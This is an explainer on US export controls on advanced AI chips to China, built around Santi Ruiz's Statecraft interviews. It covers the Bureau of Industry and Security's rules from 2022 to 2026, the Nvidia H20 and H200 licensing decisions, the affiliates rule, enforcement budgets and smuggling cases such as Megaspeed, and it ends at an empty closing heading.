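# Santi Ruiz's Statecraft interviews on US chip export controls

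## The interviews and the rules they discuss

The editor and journalist Santi Ruiz has run Statecraft, an interview series about how policy gets made, since 2023. Several guests have discussed the US export controls on advanced AI chips. These rules bar companies from sending the chips, or the machines that make them, to China without the US government's permission. The current controls date from October 2022, and Washington has tightened and loosened them several times since. People who worked on them still disagree about how much they hold China back.

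### Ruiz and his series

The series began as exit interviews with civil servants who had just left their posts and were newly free to talk, as Ruiz explained at the start of Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. He has since added political scientists, economists, elected officials and people still in office. The idea came from Tom Kalil, once the second-ranking official in Barack Obama's White House science office. The name comes from *Informing Statecraft*, a book by Angelo Codevilla, who thought American intelligence agencies in the Cold War could not see things from the KGB's point of view, as Ruiz mentions in Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023). At the time, the interviews came out only as text. Most are now podcast episodes of about an hour, with a transcript that Ruiz and his editors trim for clarity and annotate in square brackets. By mid-November 2026 the podcast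 had 82 episodes.

Ruiz built the series while he was editorial director at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. He has since left. In September 2026, he told *Statecraft* listeners that he was now journalist-in-residence at the School of Government and Policy at Johns Hopkins University, a new school whose first students arrive in 2028.

The IFP connection matters because the institute has argued for chip controls, and Ruiz is open about having a side. In one transcript he inserted a note that IFP sees significant risk in exporting to China the H20, an Nvidia chip built to fit under the US limits. He still challenged one guest who shares his side. When Daleep Singh, a former Biden official, complained that Washington had got little from Beijing in return for chip licences, Ruiz asked whether the return of Chinese rare earth exports wasn't a fairly large gain.

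### Who spoke, and from where

Two interviews discuss the controls at some length. The first, of 10 September 2025, is with Dean Ball, who had been a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy until a few weeks earlier. He was the main author of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI policy document of July 2025. His old office controls no budget and, by his account, has no formal power, so he observed the work on the chip rules from close by, without authority over it. He saw first-hand how the Trump administration worked in 2025, but he acknowledges that his account of how the Biden administration wrote its chip rules comes from what others told him.

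The second interview is *One Year of Trump's Economic Statecraft*, which Statecraft published on 27 January 2026. It has three guests. Daleep Singh served twice in the Biden White House as deputy national security adviser for international economics. Peter Harrell was senior director for international economics there, with a joint appointment to the National Security Council and the National Economic Council. Arnab Datta is director of policy implementation at IFP and Ruiz's colleague there. Ruiz chose them as thoughtful liberals who could assess Trump's first year back in office, though Singh and Harrell were judging their successors. They recorded the conversation on 14 January, one day after the administration issued a rule letting Nvidia sell high-end AI chips to China, so their comments on it are first reactions.

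Three other conversations touch on the subject more briefly. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation and a former director of the intelligence agencies' research fund, spoke in November 2023 about where America's lead in chips came from, but not about export controls. Michael Kratsios, US chief technology officer in Trump's first term, discussed the controls at a September 2024 panel that became Statecraft's *How to Rebuild the Arsenal of Democracy*. He returned in October 2025 as Trump's science adviser. This second interview needs more caution than the first because Statecraft told readers that Kratsios could speak only on certain topics and that the White House had yet to clear the video.

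No official of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that writes and enforces the chip rules, appears among the podcast guests listed for June 2025 to mid-June 2026 or for September to mid-November 2026. The closest was a December 2025 *Statecraft* interview with three founders of the CHIPS Program Office, which is also part of the Commerce Department but was set up to award $39 billion in subsidies for US chip factories. The bureau's leaders have given their side elsewhere, as Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, did at length in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. The *Statecraft* guests are mostly White House staff and outside analysts, who can describe the pressures on a rule better than the work of drafting it or deciding on licences.

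### What the law lets BIS do

BIS controls "dual-use" items, which are goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. According to PolicyRisk's *Export Controls & Dual-Use Technology*, its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, its rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations, and the State Department runs a separate system for arms.

Most American exports need no licence. Whether an export needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS keeps a list of controlled items with technical descriptions, and the regulations show which destinations require a licence for each item. For example, a company that wants to sell an AI chip to a data centre in Shanghai must apply to BIS if the chip's computing power exceeds the limit in the rules. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy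 before it decides.

BIS also sets out in the regulations how it will treat an application. It will judge applications for some exports case by case on their merits, but for others it applies a "presumption of denial", which comes close to a ban. An administration can therefore loosen a control considerably by changing the standard of review, without taking anything off the list.

The Entity List is a list of organisations to which exports need a licence. It targets the buyer instead of the product, so it can cover ordinary goods that a neighbouring firm could buy freely. A committee of several departments can add a name by majority vote, but removal requires a unanimous vote and can be slow. The Wire China's *A Really Powerful Tool* (2025) describes a Singaporean company whose lawyer, Doug Jacobson, was still pleading with senior Commerce officials at the start of Trump's first term to take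 it off the list. He described the company as "in limbo".

For years a listed company could get around the list by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed organisations, which added over 20,000 companies by The Wire China's count. The extension infuriated the Chinese government. In November 2025 the US suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce.

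Both of these tools would be weak if they stopped at the American border, because factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced chips. The foreign direct product rule therefore applies US law to goods made abroad using certain American technology or tools. For example, if a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC may need a US licence to deliver it because its production lines contain American machines, even though the chip never passes through the United States. The rule has a broad reach because almost every advanced chip factory uses American equipment.

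This reach is fairly new. Scowcroft's *Export Controls Beyond Security* dates the change to 2019, when US controls began to move from restrictions on particular firms to broad rules that apply outside the country. The controls still depend on other governments, which Washington has had to persuade or press to adopt matching restrictions.

### Why chips, and why the machines that make them

Kratsios told Ruiz in 2024 that if one believes China's development of AI for military use depends on access to the best chips, then it makes sense to restrict those chips. Someone who doubts this premise, because they think Chinese engineers can do nearly as well with weaker chips or with more of them, has much less reason to want the controls.

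A second premise is that China cannot easily buy or build the same thing elsewhere. Matheny described the barriers around chip manufacturing as an accident of history, not something democracies are inherently good at. The United States led in semiconductors from the 1950s, so the firms that design chips and build the machinery grew up there. When manufacturing moved away, it went to close allies, which left a handful of friendly countries holding every stage that matters. Matheny did not draw this conclusion, but the same history suggests that a determined rival can work to erode the lead, because it rests on inertia.

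The controls also cover chipmaking tools, because a ban on chips alone would give Chinese firms a strong reason to make their own, and with free access to foreign machinery they might manage it quickly. Kratsios told Ruiz in 2025 that the effort started in Trump's first term, with export controls on advanced lithography equipment, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. This is slightly imprecise, because the most advanced of these machines come from ASML, a Dutch company, and the Dutch government withheld the licence under heavy American pressure.

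Ball thought there was a reasonable case for treating chips and chipmaking tools differently. The US would sell China a limited number of good chips, to keep its companies dependent on American suppliers, while tightening the controls on tools.

All this was a departure for BIS. Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at Commerce under Obama, described the older approach in *Kevin Wolf's Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee*. Traditional controls came out of agreements among many countries, targeted no particular adversary and focused on items with a fairly direct link to weapons. The actions since early 2022 respond to strategic threats from China and Russia. AI chips have no special connection to any weapon, so the case against exporting them rests on what a rival state might achieve with a great deal of computing power.

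### The rules from October 2022 to late 2026

BIS built the system in four steps under Biden.

- October 2022. BIS required licences for exports to China of AI chips above a set level of performance, and of tools for making advanced chips. It used the foreign direct product rule to catch chips made abroad, and it stopped Americans from helping Chinese plants produce advanced chips without a licence. The Wire China describes BIS before this date as a little-known part of the government; afterwards it was one of the chief regulators of Nvidia.
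- October 2023. Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just under the first limits, so BIS changed the way it measured them. It also required licences for some forty more countries, through which chips might pass on their way to China, and for buyers anywhere in the world with a parent company in China.
- December 2024. BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, along with more types of tools. It widened the foreign direct product rule again and put about 140 more organisations on the Entity List. Welch and Schneider (2024), in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, complained the next day that Chinese firms had been stockpiling and that the new rules might already be partly out of date.
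- January 2025. A week before Biden left office, BIS published the Framework for AI Diffusion, which The Cipher Brief's *To Beat China, America Must Balance AI Innovation with National Security* treats as the culmination of the series. It would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere. Close allies got broad exemptions, most other countries faced caps on how much computing power they could import, and China and other embargoed states remained shut out.

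The last of these never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework. Ball, who still likes the idea of a worldwide licensing rule, told Ruiz that Biden's version was too complicated and that the way it sorted countries had caused offence.

Since then policy has both loosened and tightened, though the loosening is more visible. The administration allowed sales of the H20 again and later permitted the much more powerful H200. Teer (2025), in *Tech War 2.0*, places these decisions soon after Beijing cut off supplies of critical minerals, and Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, thinks that fear of those mineral controls pushed Washington into a technological détente. Singh made the same connection in January 2026, saying "we're trading chips for rare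 earths". None of the three took part in the decisions, and the order of events is consistent with this motive but doesn't prove it. Kratsios had told Ruiz only three months earlier that keeping the most advanced chips from adversaries was still the policy.

Other measures tighten the controls. BIS (2026) issued an interim rule on remote access to advanced computing, to align it more closely with the controls on physical shipments. Kratsios had described the gap in 2024, citing a press report that the Chinese company iFlytek, unable to buy Nvidia's A100 chips, had trained its models on them through an American cloud provider. The administration has also moved to stop chips from reaching Chinese companies' units outside mainland China, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Demystifying America's Chips War With China*, a commentary that supports the step. The October 2023 rule had already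 imposed some of these restrictions.

In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee also advanced a group of export control bills. The Chip Security Act, also before Congress that month, would require companies to verify that exported AI chips stay where the licence allows, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who now heads BIS, appeared before the same committee in July to discuss the bureau's 2027 budget. *Export Controls Are Entering a New Era* (Torres, 2026) reports that he told members the bureau remained focused on protecting the "crown jewels" of the American economy. By then Nvidia had been allowed to seek H200 sales in China for about half a year.

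## Who writes the rules

BIS, part of the Commerce Department, publishes every chip rule, but other people often decide what goes into it. In Statecraft's September 2025 interview, Dean Ball told Ruiz that staff in the Eisenhower building, next to the West Wing, heavily influenced the controls on AI chips under Biden, though he knew this only secondhand. He said the Trump White House still talked to Commerce but, "generally speaking", left the department's rules to the department.

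### Holding the pen

In Washington's interagency process, a draft policy goes to every department with a stake in it. Each department comments and then gives its approval, which officials call clearance. Some comments improve the text, but others contradict each other, and whoever keeps the master draft has to choose between them. Officials call this "holding the pen", and Ball considered it a source of power for an office that otherwise had little. When he wrote the AI Action Plan, he sent each department only the passages that concerned it, partly to prevent leaks and delays. This created something more like 20 or even 40 small interagency processes running side by side. Commerce saw nearly the whole plan because so much of it concerned Commerce.

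The Action Plan only makes recommendations, whereas an export control binds companies. Commerce normally writes the chip rules, so the White House has to influence them by setting the task, calling the meetings and settling disputes. In most administrations the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign and defence policy staff, does much of this work.

In late May 2025 Marco Rubio, who was both Secretary of State and national security adviser, reorganised the NSC. Many of its technology projects went by default to Ball's office, and anything related to AI went to Ball himself. He told Ruiz that his office gained standing inside the White House but may have lost some in its dealings with departments. A cabinet secretary finds it hard to resist the president's senior staff when they all agree, and the NSC was no longer adding its support. The Wire China reported that Trump had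 already fired David Feith, the head of the NSC's technology team, in April. The administration later closed the team, which had played a key role in designing the Biden controls.

### The Biden White House and its controls

Former officials largely support Ball's account of the Biden years. Several told The Wire China that Tarun Chhabra of the NSC was a key architect of the controls. Before joining the administration, Chhabra and several colleagues had argued for controls on chips and chipmaking tools while working at a Georgetown University think tank. Jason Matheny, who led the think tank and whom Ruiz interviewed in 2023, also went to work for Biden. The group had instructions to start on the tool controls as early as the presidential transition.

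The department that drafts a rule has the last word only if nobody higher up steps in. The best evidence is a dispute over the October 2023 rule. Commerce, then under Gina Raimondo, drafted the rule and proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800, a version of its A100 made for the Chinese market. According to one person familiar with the debate, three other departments and the White House rejected the idea.

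Commerce still had a good deal of influence. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, told The Wire China that he and his colleagues went through a checklist before each major control. They asked what they wanted to achieve, whether the control would achieve it, whether anyone could enforce it, how it would affect industry, whether they needed allies and what retaliation was likely. Estevez describes some decisions as his own, including the decision not to pursue a rule on subsidiaries of listed companies. The White House seems to have set the direction and settled the big disputes, while BIS worked out much of what a rule would do in practice.

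### Drawing a line around a chip

Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing at BIS under Biden, called the job of deciding what to control "a fraught process". For AI chips, the October 2023 rule relied on two numbers. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

The formula includes a factor of two because chipmakers count each multiplication and each addition as a separate operation. Anyone can therefore take the trillions of operations per second from a specification sheet and multiply them by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

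The second number is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

BIS added it to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit by combining many small chips. For chips meant for data centres, the October 2023 limits on sales to China were as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
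| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Licence, unless BIS cleared the sale after advance notice |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Licence, unless BIS cleared the sale after advance notice |

Nvidia rates the H20 at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368. It does twice as many 8-bit operations, so the TPP is the same at that precision. The chip measures about 814 square millimetres, for a performance density of about 2.9. The H20 was therefore outside all four rows of the table, but it missed the third by only 32 TPP points and would have fallen into it if Nvidia had made the chip two per cent faster.

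The H100, Nvidia's leading chip when the controls began, is nowhere near the line. Its fastest version performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 15,800 and a performance density of about 19. Both figures are more than three times the upper limits. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros in the calculation, but BIS doesn't count that.)

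A published limit gives chipmakers a target to design for. China accounted for 21 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2022, and slowing down an existing chip costs far less than giving up a market of that size. The first rule, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia sold the A800, which had the A100's computing power but slower links. BIS dropped the link-speed test in 2023, so Nvidia made the H20, which had less computing power but fast memory. Neither rule's limits include memory speed, although it matters a great deal for running a finished AI model. The H20's memory transfers about 4 terabytes of data per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100.

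Another weakness is that a limit on each chip's performance doesn't limit how many chips a buyer can have. When Trump suggested in August 2025 that he might allow a weakened version of Nvidia's next-generation chip, Saif Khan, who helped design the Biden controls, told The Wire China that unlimited sales would amount to cancelling the policy. Chinese companies, he said, could make up the difference by buying more. Ball's proposal to Ruiz would address this by capping the number sold. The government would allow a chip a fixed percentage better than China's best, so the performance limit would rise as Chinese chips improved. Companies would also know from the cap roughly what share of the world's chip production was going to China.

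### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule and could sell it to China without a licence until April 2025, when the Trump administration told the company it needed one. Ruiz misdates the ban on H20 exports to 2023 in a note he added to the Ball transcript. By notifying a single company, the government could stop one product without changing the limits for everyone. Biden officials had used the same method for the A100 and H100 in August 2022, weeks before the first rule came out.

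The administration reversed itself within months, saying in July that it would grant licences for the H20. In August it agreed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from their China chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had been able to bypass the bureaucracy and appeal directly to Trump, according to The Wire China. By late August the administration had not put the revenue terms into a rule, but BIS had already approved some licences, so Nvidia could ship some chips without paying.

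In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the H200, and BIS issued the rule implementing this on 13 January 2026. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100, with more and faster memory. Estevez called it "multiples better" than the line his team had drawn, and its TPP is in fact more than three times the upper limit. BIS left the limits in place, but applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6.5 terabytes per second now get a case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial.

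The government's share also rose to 25 per cent, which *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) describes as a tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a tariff collected when the chips enter the United States, before they go on to China, is easier to defend in court.

On Statecraft's January episode, Peter Harrell saw the H200 rule as part of a wider change in the second half of 2025, when Trump decided he wanted a managed trading relationship with China. Daleep Singh said policy had moved from containment to "monetization" and compared the new system to "a tolled drawbridge". He thought this was a serious mistake. When Ruiz asked how the administration chose its tools against China, Singh said a flippant answer would be that it all came down to "one man's reaction function", a central bankers' term for how a policymaker responds to events.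 Arnab Datta asked what explained two very different decisions. Officials had convinced Trump to hold back Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips, yet the administration had licensed the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Citing work by IFP colleagues, he said the Hopper sales could wipe out the American lead in computing power.

Singh and Harrell were watching from outside, but their accounts agree with The Wire China's reporting that Trump made the important chip decisions. This doesn't quite contradict Ball, who was talking about how agencies write rules, and who also told Ruiz that Trump prefers to work through cabinet secretaries he knows well. But BIS specialists had a smaller role than his description might suggest. The Wire China reports that the administration drafted its May 2025 controls on chip design software without BIS staff. A former State Department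 official said that a few people were making more and more of the decisions on AI, particularly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser. "Let Commerce do it" may have meant leaving the decisions to Lutnick.

### The affiliates rule

The rule on subsidiaries that Estevez had decided against became policy under Trump in September 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) counts direct and indirect stakes, and adds together the shares of different owners, to decide whether listed organisations own half of a company. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, gives an example in which one listed company owns 35 per cent of a firm and another owns 15 per cent. Together they own half, so the restrictions apply to the firm. If that firm owns half of another company, the restrictions apply there too, even though the original owners' combined stake in it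 is only 25 per cent. An exporter that knows a buyer has a listed owner, but can't find out how large the stake is, must get a licence.

Estevez saw the logic but preferred to investigate companies and list them one by one. He told The Wire China that some subsidiaries are harmless, and that cutting them off costs American and allied companies revenue for no security benefit. He also thought companies would struggle to work out who owned whom, because his own officials struggled with it too.

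Trade talks soon led to a pause in the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke publicly about the pause on 30 October 2025, and BIS formalised it in November, according to ECTI's *BIS Imposes One-Year Suspension of the Affiliates Rule*. The White House presented the pause as part of its deal with China, but it covered every country, as Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) points out, so Russian subsidiaries also benefited.

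The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. Bessent signalled in September that the administration would extend it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) sets the new date at 10 January 2027. China matched this by extending the suspension of its own controls on 16 American organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Exporters can't ignore ownership in the meantime, because selling to a subsidiary that acts as a front for a listed company would probably still break the law.

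BIS wrote this rule, but its fate has depended on negotiations with Beijing. Singh told Ruiz that the US has scattered its economic tools across too many agencies, with export controls at Commerce, sanctions at Treasury and State, and tariffs at the US Trade Representative's office. He would like to create a single Department of Economic Security.

### Treasury takes over the pen

The division of powers led to an open quarrel in November 2026 over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent said on television that Treasury, State, the Pentagon and the Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Formally, a majority of the committee that runs the list can add a name. Bessent's complaint suggests that in practice Commerce could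 delay a listing that most of the other departments supported.

Caputo and Curi give a more dramatic account, based on six unnamed sources. They report that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick stalled each time. Lutnick warned that the measures would start a trade war with China. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick, but did not immediately comment on the other allegations. The sources quoted are mostly critical of Lutnick, so some of the detail may be one-sided. Trump later acknowledged the tension between the two departments and suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

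Even the limit Trump wanted was unclear. *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) reported Bessent as saying the president had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s". The administration had approved the H200 ten months earlier, and that chip has the same TPP as the H100 but better memory.

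Two days after Bessent's interview, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its rule on remote access, which covers Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres abroad. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the NSC. This is a remarkable statement from an agency about its own rule, and it is hard to reconcile with Ball's account of a White House that leaves chip rules to Commerce, though Ball was describing the administration as he had known it more than a year earlier.

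The new rule also applies a TPP threshold to combined computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, or roughly 760 H100s. A data centre can't avoid this threshold by using a larger number of weaker chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for many American companies there. It formally removes most of Biden's AI diffusion framework, which had stayed in the regulations for 18 months after the administration disowned it.

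Bessent went to Asia with Trump that week. After the trip, he told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that Nvidia's exports to China needed no further limits, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). His department is not among the four that normally review chip licences.

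## Enforcement, staffing and smuggling

Commerce investigators began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, two years before Bessent complained about the company on television, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The Justice Department later asked for the case and took it over. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", and by the start of December 2026 no charges were public. BIS has a few hundred people to enforce its rules around the world, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, says they have more cases than they can handle.

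### From application to prosecution

When a company applies for a licence, the three departments that BIS consults normally have 30 days to give their views, and a committee settles disagreements. An executive order allows 90 days for the whole process, although time spent waiting for information may not count towards that limit. BIS can also attach conditions, such as a ban on resale. GAO, Congress's audit office, thinks BIS should consult the other departments before it changes or removes those conditions. This work requires engineers who can judge how a chip or machine could be misused.

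Much of the checking falls to the seller. Exporters must watch for warning signs, such as a customer with no history in the business, and the law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In most of the alleged smuggling cases described in Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), a little-known company ordered and received far more AI chips than it had a clear use for. A seller that asks hard questions may lose the sale, so these checks depend a good deal on sellers' fear of getting caught. eNCA's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain when he appeared before a Senate committee in December 2026. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell the finished machines to data centres or cloud providers, so Nvidia may be two sales away from the company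 that ends up with its chips.

After delivery, BIS can send someone to check whether the goods are where the buyer promised they would be. It had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas in July 2026, according to Kessler's testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). They cover all controlled products, not only chips, and need the host government's cooperation. A visit shows only where a chip was that day.

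Agents investigate suspected violations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put their workload at 26 cases and 19 leads per agent. Kessler told the committee that his officials have heavier workloads than their counterparts at similar agencies, and that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". He was asking for money at the time, but the bureau's own caseload figures support him.

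At the end of an investigation, BIS can fine a company or cut it off from American exports. Criminal cases go to the Justice Department, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, and Kessler said it had already doubled the 2025 total for administrative penalties by July 2026. He picked out three settlements:

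- Applied Materials, $252 million, over the illegal transshipment of chipmaking tools
- Cadence Design Systems, $95 million, over exports of chip design software
- Bosch, $36 million, over microelectronics and automotive software that went to a company on the Entity List

None of these involved AI chips. The totals show that BIS has become much tougher on large companies, but they reveal little about whether it can catch a smuggling ring.

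### The budget

Congress gave BIS $141 million for fiscal 2022, when the bureau was preparing the first chip rules. By 2025 the figure was $191 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). For 2026 BIS asked for 830 positions and $303 million, 59 per cent more than in 2025. Trump signed the final act on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The committee puts the bureau's share at $235 million, an increase of 23 per cent over 2025.

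BIS's request for 2027 is far larger, at $450 million and 1,077 positions. According to *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*, the money would pay for 290 more enforcement agents and 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases. The enforcement unit would grow from 299 positions to 669, and the number of officials abroad from 25 to 65. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million but is not yet law. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still preparing the text of the bill in mid-November, six weeks after the fiscal year began.

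Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, as Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports. The 2025 penalties support his claim, since they totaled more than two and a half times the enforcement unit's $122 million budget for 2026. But the big settlements came from established companies that could afford to pay, and a firm that exists only to move chips into China may have no money left for a fine by the time an agent finds it.

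Licensing would get much less than enforcement. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides*, a law firm's reading of the request, finds the increase "focused almost entirely on enforcement". The main addition for licensing is 38 engineers and technical experts, who would also have to help with criminal cases. Exporters had reason to want more for licensing. Reuters reported in August 2025 that turmoil at BIS had stalled thousands of licence applications, and one official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years.

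Some of the delay may be deliberate. Kessler complained in his testimony that BIS used to rubber-stamp licences, even for sensitive technology and companies on the Entity List. If BIS now examines each application more closely without adding reviewers, each will take longer and the queue will grow.

### Decisions that wait for the secretary

More staff wouldn't help with a decision that only the secretary can make. Ruiz raised this problem in a September 2025 Statecraft conversation with Dean Ball, who had praised the Trump administration for running policy through cabinet secretaries and clear lines of command. Ruiz said decisions could pile up at the top, and cited reports from that May that Lutnick was personally approving every contract above $100,000. The reports focused on the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the department's weather and ocean agency. More than 200 of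 its contracts were waiting for Lutnick and another 5,700 were due to expire that year, and some of the contracts were for office supplies.

Ball agreed that this was a "failure mode" of the management style, but thought it depended on the person. Some secretaries are "total micromanagers", he said, and others are happy to delegate, but he didn't say which kind Lutnick was. He also thought the habit spreads. If a secretary wants to see everything, deputies have a reason to become gatekeepers too, to keep their own staff from going straight to the secretary.

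Neither man connected this to chips, but there are signs of the same problem in chip controls. Bessent's complaint about the Megaspeed listing and the anonymous accounts of Lutnick's stalling both describe a decision held up at the top of the department. These were a few large decisions with consequences for relations with China, though, and any secretary would want a say in them, whereas the contract rule covered routine purchases. The licensing backlog looks closer to the contract problem because it affected thousands of ordinary applications, but a shortage of reviewers or a stricter policy could also have caused it.

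### What the CHIPS office could do and BIS can't

Another part of the same department hired quickly. In Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?*, Mike Schmidt, Todd Fisher and Sara Myers describe how they built the office that awarded subsidies to chip factories. Schmidt became its first employee in September 2022. The office had about 100 people by the following June and eventually grew to about 180. Myers said hiring took about 67 days on average, compared with a government benchmark of 80 and an actual government average of about 101.

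They had unusual advantages. Congress had set aside $780 million for administration, so they could plan for decades without worrying about the next budget, and they had no practical cap on headcount. The law let them hire up to 25 people at salaries above those of senior civil servants. The government's personnel office also gave them special authority to choose candidates directly and skip much of the usual hiring process. Myers said she had never had a single position of that kind in 16 years of government service.

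Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, treated recruitment as part of her own job. She assigned a senior member of her staff to it full-time and met candidates the team wanted to win over. She was involved in the details, but in contrast to the bottleneck Ruiz described to Ball, she asked what she could do to speed things up.

The department's inspector general acknowledged that the office had exceeded its hiring goals, but still criticised it for not having a comprehensive workforce plan. Myers called this "absolutely absurd". Her irritation is understandable, though an agency that hires permanent staff with public money needs such a plan more than a team with one big job to finish does.

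BIS could borrow some of this. Faster hiring authority would help it find chip engineers, and so would a secretary who made the calls. The money is harder to copy, because BIS depends on what Congress gives it each year and can't safely promise jobs based on a budget request. The CHIPS office attracted bankers and industry veterans for two or three years, and most of the younger recruits have since returned to the private sector with better careers. BIS, however, needs trained investigators who stay long enough to follow a case through several countries and into court. Fisher said at the time that nothing about the CHIPS effort seemed "repeatable or sustainable", which is why the three are now writing up what they learned.

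### How many chips get through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, and estimates vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That range suggests smuggling was substantial but is too wide to establish its scale with much precision.

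Megaspeed shows why the numbers are so uncertain. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald recounts that when Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia has since said that it identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but hasn't said how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Even after the audit, the number of chips it diverted could be anywhere from zero to about 50,000.

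Two people who know a former Megaspeed executive told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. It isn't clear how many of these chips Megaspeed bought. For comparison, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China legally since Trump allowed the sales.

Huang insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told senators that, regretfully, he did believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. His statement ends the dispute over whether smuggling happens, though not over its scale.

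The criminal cases are large, but few have been resolved. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas man and his company had pleaded guilty over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The same day, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

A bigger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with diverting servers to China through Southeast Asia. A Bangkok company reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth. Grunewald points out that those servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Before shipping an order, a seller could simply check whether there is enough electricity available to run it. The head of Aperia, an early Nvidia cloud partner, is being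 prosecuted in Singapore and has pleaded not guilty.

Smuggling is also easy to confuse with remote access. Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal until the November 2026 rule. Stricter border enforcement would not have affected these rentals.

### Finding the chips

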